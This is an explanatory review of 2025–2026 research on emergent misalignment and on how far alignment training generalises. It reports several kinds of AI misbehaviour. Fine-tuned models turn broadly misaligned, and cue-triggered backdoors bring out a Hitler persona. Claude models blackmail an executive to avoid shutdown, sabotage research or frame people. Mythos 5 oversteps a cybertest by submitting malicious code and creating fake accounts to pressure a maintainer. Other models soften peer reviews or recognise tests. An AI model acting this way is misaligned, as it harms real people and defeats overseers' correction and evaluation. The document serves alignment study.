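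They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Some of these characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice. Fine-tuning can therefore fit the bad advice by strengthening such a character, which also brings out its other habits. The toxic persona is only part of this. Strengthening it led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature linked to satire did produce factual errors.

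Ordinary mistakes in mathematics may not have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 5,000 poor human-written answers to mathematics questions, they found less than 1% misalignment after excluding incoherent models. The toxic persona feature was not very active either. But the models became incoherent within a few training steps, so the experiment could not rule out an effect from human errors.

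### What it takes to keep bad advice narrow

In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. When they added good advice on other subjects, the model still became broadly misaligned even with bad medical advice making up only a sixth of the data. At a dilution of one to twelve, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

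The researchers succeeded by penalising changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects:

total loss = error on the bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence on other subjects

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities for its next word have moved from the original model's, and λ is the weight of the penalty. For the simplest kind of fine-tuning tested, the best value of λ was a million. With the penalty, a model could give bad medical advice up to 65% of the time while giving no misaligned answers to the general questions.

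Some models trained with weaker penalties seemed to have learned only the narrow behaviour, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning. They had also learned the general behaviour, but too weakly for it to show before then.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues then compared the narrow solution with the general one. The general solution fitted the bad medical advice better and required smaller changes to the network. Adding noise to each solution's changes damaged the narrow solution more. When they removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the narrow solution turned into the general one. The medical training was still pushing the model towards whatever fitted the data best, so this result does not mean that a narrow exception would spread without further training.

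One of the researchers offered a possible explanation in the comments. A narrow model has to recognise a question as medical before it gives bad advice, and training heavily penalises the cases it misses. Suppose that a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 90%. A narrow model gives it 95% when it recognises the question, but misses one question in 20 and gives the bad answer only 0.1% there. Their average probabilities are almost equal, at 90.0% and 90.3%, but their average costs are very different:

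general: −log2(0.9) = 0.15 bits

narrow: 0.95 × −log2(0.95) + 0.05 × −log2(0.001) = 0.57 bits

A reader objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. Someone replied that a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and that even a little doubt would increase the penalty. This explanation was still a hypothesis. Another reader thought it missed the more interesting question of why a model treats bad medical advice and bad political opinions as the same kind of thing.

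### From bad medical advice to one wrong sum

An arithmetic exception that covers too much can take fewer bits to describe than a narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues similarly found that a language model's weights needed smaller changes to produce the broad behaviour than the narrow one. The broad behaviour appeared even when five sixths of the training data contradicted it, which description length alone would not predict.

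The answer 555 to 222 + 222 might be easier to confine than bad medical advice, because a model can recognise those symbols with near certainty and a single sum gives it little to generalise from. Soligo, Turner and colleagues got a narrow solution without the penalty by training repeatedly on a few examples, about 4 with their smaller set of trainable weights and 15 to 25 with a larger one. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. The models may have memorised the examples as isolated points, as the clock networks did with false sums. A trainer who wanted the exception to work for apples as well as symbols would need more varied examples, which would also give the exception more chances to spread.

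The best evidence on wrong mathematics comes from Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*. They had a language model write wrong solutions to school word problems and then rewrite them three times, making them worse each time. Another model graded the solutions, and the researchers sorted them into five sets. For a problem whose answer was 108, a solution in the mildest set correctly reached 120 × 0.90 and then gave 110. One in the worst set misread the numbers and multiplied 480 by 0.5 to get 240.

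After training on the mildest set, the model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions. After training on the worst set, it did so for more than 60%, with little loss of general ability. The less plausible the training answers were to the original model, the more misaligned it became. This was also true for trivia, cooking and sports. Wang and colleagues had found slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong answers than from obviously wrong ones. But they classed absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those, which may explain part of the difference.

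After training on the worst errors, the model answered new questions wrongly when it had to use its own words, but it still assigned more probability to the true answer in a multiple-choice test.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues next changed one fact at a time, using 12 facts that the model firmly believed. They generated the false training answers in two ways. In the first, they told the model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. In the second, they described a world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. For 11 of the 12 facts, the model became less misaligned with the second method than with the first. With the first method, misalignment correlated with how strongly the model still represented the true fact (r = 0.96).

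Twelve facts are too few to settle the cause, and the wording may have contributed, since word counts alone could distinguish the two kinds of training text. But the result suggests a further problem with 555, which no consistent story can support. A model trained to say 555 would probably still represent the answer as 444, and this kind of mismatch went with the most misalignment here. The exception might then spread as a habit of saying things the model represents as false, even if every other sum stayed correct. This is still a guess, because no model in these experiments was trained on a single false sum.

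A developer might not notice the danger in the data. A standard safety filter flagged most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice, but at most 2.2% of any dataset with a false fact.

### Behaviour that depends on a cue

Sometimes the bad behaviour spreads only to questions that share something with the training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In Betley and colleagues' original paper, for example, a model trained on number sequences became misaligned only when cues from its training were present.

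Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When the fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But the training also affected its answers on other topics connected with the sea. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

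They got a stronger effect by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on the usual questions. But when it had to write its answers as a Python string, which resembled the code training, 22.3% were misaligned. Mixing in good data therefore confined the behaviour in this case, but it still appeared outside the original coding task. Soligo, Turner and colleagues did not manage to confine it with medical advice, but they also used a different model.

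*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, late 2025) shows how much a model can infer from data that look harmless. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the training set included 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Each of these questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. The trained model normally said it was ChatGPT, but when a question used the unusual format, it could take on Hitler's identity and become broadly misaligned. In Dubiński and colleagues' own runs, it gave Hitler as its name 31% of the time. Learning one identity that accounts for all 90 answers is simpler than learning 90 unrelated preferences.

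Removing misalignment can also be harder than it looks. Wang and colleagues got a misaligned GPT-4o to behave well on their test with 35 small training steps on secure code. Training on good health advice worked nearly as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery but traces it largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could make models misaligned and then aligned again repeatedly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when told to answer as a Python string, about ten times the rate without that instruction.

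### Naming the behaviour in the training prompt

The control with a teacher suggests that giving the model a reason for the bad behaviour during training may limit the spread. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added to the training examples an instruction that asked for the unwanted trait, and left it out when they used the model. In a simple test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers all written in Spanish and in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompt, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

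They used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three kinds of training data, including insecure code. This prompt almost eliminated the broad misalignment, and the models still showed the narrow behaviour without it. A similar prompt that mentioned no bad behaviour had no such effect. They argue that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

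If the training prompt told the model to say that 222 + 222 = 555, the model might learn to say so only when told, just as it learned to speak Spanish only when told. A trainer who wanted to keep the exception but prevent wider dishonesty would probably do better to name the dishonesty in the prompt instead.

The method leaves some misalignment behind. Tan and colleagues could still produce it by telling a model that it wrote insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that even prompts such as "You are a truthful assistant" could trigger misaligned answers in models trained this way, but not in the original model. In the Hitler experiment, they trained models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Afterwards most of the models rarely or never gave Hitler's name without a prompt, but nearly always did when the researchers restored the instruction. Telling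 a model never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the identity back.

The teaching control has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when a question mentioned preparing material for a class. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%. Dubiński and colleagues also found less triggered misalignment when models trained on answers they had written themselves, or on answers that included written reasoning, but neither change reliably removed it.

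### How much depends on the test and the model

Many studies measure emergent misalignment by asking the same eight questions and using another language model to grade the answers. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment with insecure code. A score of this size is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything like malice. But not all fine-tuning has this effect. Tan and colleagues found misalignment after training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and none after training it to express popular ones.

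Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a broader test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 sets of data under the same settings, and left out test items from the subject of the training. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

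shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The number in each name gives the model's size in billions of weights, and size had no clear relation to the shift. Ministral also lost general ability, which may have raised its score. The two newest models changed least, but Domingues and colleagues suspect their fine-tuning method had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it left much of that model's unusual design untouched. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues got their rate of over 60% from Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier model in the same series, with a learning rate five times as high. Qwen3.8-27B's low score may therefore come as much from gentler training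 as from greater robustness.

One of the 13 sets contained wrong mathematics. Averaged over the eight models, training on it produced no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions but caused a shift of 0.31 in deception. A shift of that size would raise a model's rate of deception from 60% of the items to about 72%. Training on insecure code also produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions in these models, although its effect on GPT-4o had made the phenomenon famous. Language models also graded the broader test, and the researchers trained each model only once on each set.

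The spread may be easier to predict than the term "emergent" suggests. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports how similar the original model's internal activity on 822 test questions was to its activity on the training data. The more similar a question was, the worse the answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. The researchers averaged small groups of questions before calculating this correlation, which removes much of the variation between individual answers. Changing only the format of the training data, such as from advice to code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

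Li and colleagues also doubt that the spread amounts to models taking on one general evil character. When they told models to be evil, bad answers did not consistently become more common on questions closer to the training data. The training sets also did not all push models in the same internal direction. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction linked to that training cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction from a version trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

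Ideally, developers could train the narrow behaviour fully without the side effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports an attempt to do this by varying only the learning rate over the course of training. None of the 29 learning-rate schedules, all tested on one model and one subject, fitted the training data at least as well while leaving the model better aligned elsewhere.

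## Alignment training tested away from its training examples

Companies that train AI models want good behaviour to spread beyond its training examples as readily as bad behaviour spreads after narrow fine-tuning. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each tested how far good behaviour spreads. Anthropic got large improvements in situations quite unlike its training data, while the effect of OpenAI's data weakened as the tests became more realistic.

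### Refusing the bait

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies behaved badly in invented dilemmas. In one, an email assistant could use its knowledge of an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In a longer technical account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models.

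The researchers think the problem came from a gap in the model's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. The dilemmas gave the model tools and a job to do. They suggest that in this unfamiliar setting it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AIs.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios designed to tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. The researchers first tried training it on about 10,000 examples (30 million tokens) in which an AI resisted a very similar temptation, but this reduced the rate only to 15%.

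The researchers then changed how they made the examples. They told the model generating the responses to think carefully about its role, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, then removed these instructions before training. In the new responses, the model made the same choices but was more likely to explain them in terms of ethics. Training on the best set brought the rate down to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens it fell to about 1%.

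But training on cases so close to the test did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of bad behaviour. Such training can leave developers worse off, because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place.

The best training set was much less like the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the AI only gives advice. Three million tokens of this data lowered the rate as far as 85 million tokens of traps had, and the resulting model did best overall on an older version of the audit.

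The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude finished each training example by rewriting the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model still did what the tests tempted it to do 19% of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action. Their results only partly support this, because the improved trap examples also gave reasons and still did little to improve audit results. Using training examples that differed from the test may itself have helped, since a model can't learn to give good advice on copyright just by learning to recognise one kind of trap.

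Anthropic trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the artificial traps. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on the traps.

### Principles and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the method that Slocum and colleagues used to implant false facts. Some of their documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behaved well. In one experiment, training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the constitution does not discuss the blackmail scenario and the stories did not target it. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations with users.

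Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories described the AI's reasons and state of mind, and often showed it setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism. The researchers don't know whether these details mattered, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

The good behaviour depended partly on the model thinking of itself as Claude. In one trap, Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on the constitution didn't fully solve this. Models trained this way still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, as did Opus 4.5. Dubiński and colleagues found bad behaviour that appeared only with a particular cue, and the name Claude seems to have been a similar cue for some of the good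 behaviour here.

### 230,000 documents about other AIs

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar method with much weaker results. Midtraining is a stage between a model's original training on ordinary text and its later training as a reasoner or assistant. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and made three versions:

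| Version | Midtraining data |
|---|---|
| Aligned | 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the right action |
| Misaligned | 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the wrong action |
| Baseline | None |

Each set of documents contained about 340 million tokens and included invented news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. In one plot, an AI that checks another AI's code chooses honesty over deception, while in a document from the other set, an AI in the same role notices a security flaw and says nothing about it. Both sets came from earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who had found that such documents changed how a model behaved.

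All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide or amplify the effect of the documents. All three ended up about equally capable.

On multiple-choice questions about the kinds of situations in the documents, the aligned version did best and the misaligned one worst. The gap was smaller than in the earlier work, where aligned models chose the better action about 75% of the time and misaligned ones about 60%. The gap was smaller still on questions from a textbook rather than from the scenarios behind the documents.

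In seven tests of chat behaviour, the aligned and misaligned versions usually got similar scores. The aligned version did better on the blackmail test, but the misaligned one did better on hard dilemmas about human well-being. Both did at least as well as the baseline on every test. In the last group of tests, the model acted as an agent and had chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible programming tasks. The aligned version came first on some tests and last on another, and on average the three versions did not differ significantly.

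### Why the results differ

The amount of data cannot explain why Anthropic's training generalized further than OpenAI's, since OpenAI used more than a hundred times as many tokens as Anthropic's ethical-advice dataset contained. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes training methods that AI agents devised to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For seven of the ten, a method's score had almost no correlation with the size of its training set (between −0.12 and 0.11). The methods differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that adding data to a given method would be useless.

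A more likely reason is that the two companies' documents had different subjects. Many of Anthropic's described the model's character and principles, and later training taught the model to speak as an assistant. OpenAI's documents described what various fictional AIs did, which a model could learn as a fact about fiction without applying it to itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's stories helped even when the AI in them wasn't Claude.

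The two studies also differed in the training that came between the documents and the tests. OpenAI's model went through full reasoning training that included nothing about safety. Kutasov and colleagues mostly tested their models after a small amount of general chat training. When they added reinforcement learning, they chose exercises that reward harmless behaviour.

The studies' results partly agree on blackmail, where OpenAI's aligned version also did better. They differ mainly on how far the effect extends beyond blackmail, and OpenAI ran a wider range of tests.

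OpenAI's misaligned version was also a control that Anthropic's experiments lacked. Documents about badly behaved AIs improved some scores too, so the researchers suggest that any material on the subject may make a model give more weight to alignment. A similar effect might explain some of Anthropic's improvement from documents and stories. It is less likely to explain the result for ethical advice, where rewriting the answers without changing their subject lowered the result from 19% to about 1%.

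OpenAI's study covers only one dataset and one model, but Anthropic's own researchers had also become more cautious by December, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update summarises the company's experience without giving rates, but it is notable because Anthropic had the best results.

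### Knowing the rule and breaking it

A model can also apply a value when asked about it but ignore it in the middle of a task. This happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, but AISI had also given it access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off, went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

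Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue or asked it questions about the situation.

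With about four pieces of evidence added, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would cause harm and was outside the limits of its task. With all 16 added, it still prepared or carried out the attack in all 25 runs.

A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only three of 25 runs. So it could usually follow an explicit rule for the situation, but it failed to infer that it should stop when continuing would harm a real person.

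This resembles a system that states that 222 + 222 = 555 and then uses 444 in a longer calculation. But the cause may be simpler than a conflict between two values. The model may not consider harm unless it is asked whether an attack would hurt someone. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, so carelessness doesn't explain everything. For instance, it often argued that a project containing an instruction file for Claude must be a planted target, although many human programmers use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, partly because every invalid argument they found favoured continuing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the maintainer really was a person, so valid arguments for that conclusion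 were easier to find. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, which rules out a simple lack of ability.

Other models showed the same gap. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models and slight or absent in the other four.

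Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not test this without knowing how the companies had trained the models.

Similar problems appear in more ordinary work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that when AIs ask other AIs to review their work, the instructions they give sometimes make the reviews more lenient. It tentatively attributes this to a general tendency to play down problems, which training unintentionally taught the AIs. If so, that tendency has generalized further than the honesty developers were trying to teach.

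### More capable models

If broader capability makes learned values fail, more capable models should act against them more often. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a limited target, and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside that target. They also examined the main reason models gave when they stopped short of doing so.

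| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | off limits or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | off limits or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | off limits or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | off limits or harmful |
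| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | off limits or harmful |

The rate rises with capability from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across the three OpenAI models. But GPT-5.5's score of zero is little evidence of good values, since it mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same values would have attacked more often. Some of the increase may therefore come from new ability rather than from weakened values. That would still be dangerous, and it is close to Byrnes's worry that an AI's values have to cope with options it didn't have before.

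The later Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5. If better training was responsible, greater capability doesn't have to mean a loss of values, because developers can change the training between models. Those changes also make comparing generations a poor test of Yudkowsky's prediction, which is about what happens to a trained constraint as the system that has it becomes more capable.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that among 13 models, larger ones tended to worsen more after fine-tuning on insecure code (r = 0.67). Models with over 200 billion weights accounted for most of the trend. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, had the largest drop in alignment score, 3.74 points, while the smallest models barely changed. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size, but their largest model had only 70 billion weights.

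Greater size did not protect these models from training that pushed them the wrong way, but it is unclear how much of the drop was a loss of good values. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, fell by 1.82 points even though it had little alignment training to undo. Large models may simply learn more from any given data, as they seemed to with false facts.

That would make good training more effective in large models too. Chen and colleagues found that their best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those used to develop them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports less consistent results for a midtraining method, which reduced misalignment in a model with 120 billion weights, had no consistent effect at 30 billion, and gave mixed results at 550 billion. The researchers had adjusted the method's settings for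 the 120-billion-weight model, so the weaker results at the other two sizes may be due to those settings rather than model size.

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models. They had also used their methods on every model Anthropic had released from Opus 4.5 onwards and seen improvements, but they had no systematic evidence on whether the methods work less well on larger models.

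### Skill training after value training

Of these, OpenAI's experiment comes closest to testing whether later training for skill erodes values, because the later training contained mathematics and programming but nothing about safety. In all three versions, scores on the chat tests generally rose as reinforcement learning went on, except on blackmail. On the multiple-choice questions, the aligned and baseline versions' scores stayed level or fell slightly.

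Most of these results count against the idea that skill generally erodes values. The blackmail result is harder to interpret. Soares and Yudkowsky expect constraints to fail when they obstruct a goal, and the result may fit that prediction because blackmail is the chat test in which the model faces being replaced. But another test also set a goal against a constraint, by letting the model remove safety checks to make a system more efficient, and scores on that test improved. A single exception among seven tests could easily have another cause.

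The misaligned version is a problem for the other half of the argument, that nothing corrects a mistaken value. The bad effects of its documents tended to disappear after the reasoning training, although nobody had penalised them. This looks a little like the self-correction that Christiano hoped for. But the recovery was uneven. On the multiple-choice questions, the misaligned version's score rose and then fell again. The documents may also have only taught the model what fictional AIs do, and not given it a value that needed correcting.

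Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and that scores continued to improve. But the exercises in that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was unlikely to undo those benefits. The researchers warn that standard safety data may stop being enough as companies train models on more kinds of task. In one experiment, they gave some safety exercises more varied and complex background instructions and added descriptions of tools that were of no use for the tasks. Together, these changes led to a small but significant improvement on the traps.

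Järviniemi and colleagues propose a more specific way for skill training to do damage. If a model is rewarded for finishing tasks, and finishes more of them when it concludes that an obstacle isn't real or a target is permitted, training would favour reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions, whether or not they are true. The model could still say that it must not harm real people, and mean it in some sense, while deciding in each case that nobody real is involved. The evidence for this is indirect, but it would explain why training changed the model's conduct but not the rule it stated.

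### Models that recognise a test

All these rates could be misleading if models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explained that the model had become much better at noticing tests. Its training had also included traps like those in the blackmail test, which may have taught it how to recognize such traps as well as how to behave in them.

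The drop from Mythos 5 to later Claude models has the same problem. In 2% of the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. Later Claude models did so much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from this difference.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much recognition it would take. Suppose that a later model had the same values as Mythos 5 and never attacked when it recognised a test. Then

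measured rate = 60% × (1 − share of tests recognised)

To reach Opus 5's rate of 1%, the model would have to recognise about 98% of the tests, and to reach Mythos 5.1's 0.3%, it would have to recognise 99.5%. If later models recognised fewer than that, something else must have improved as well. But a model's written reasoning may not include everything it has noticed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, so researchers who count only the suspicions a model writes down may miss some.

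A model can also misbehave because it thinks nothing around it is real, in which case a test would exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% rate might be lower on the real internet, although its attacks went beyond its instructions in either case.

Models also mistake real situations for simulations outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed signs of thinking it was in a simulation 0.76% of the time during the company's own everyday use. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 also said that a real person was simulated.
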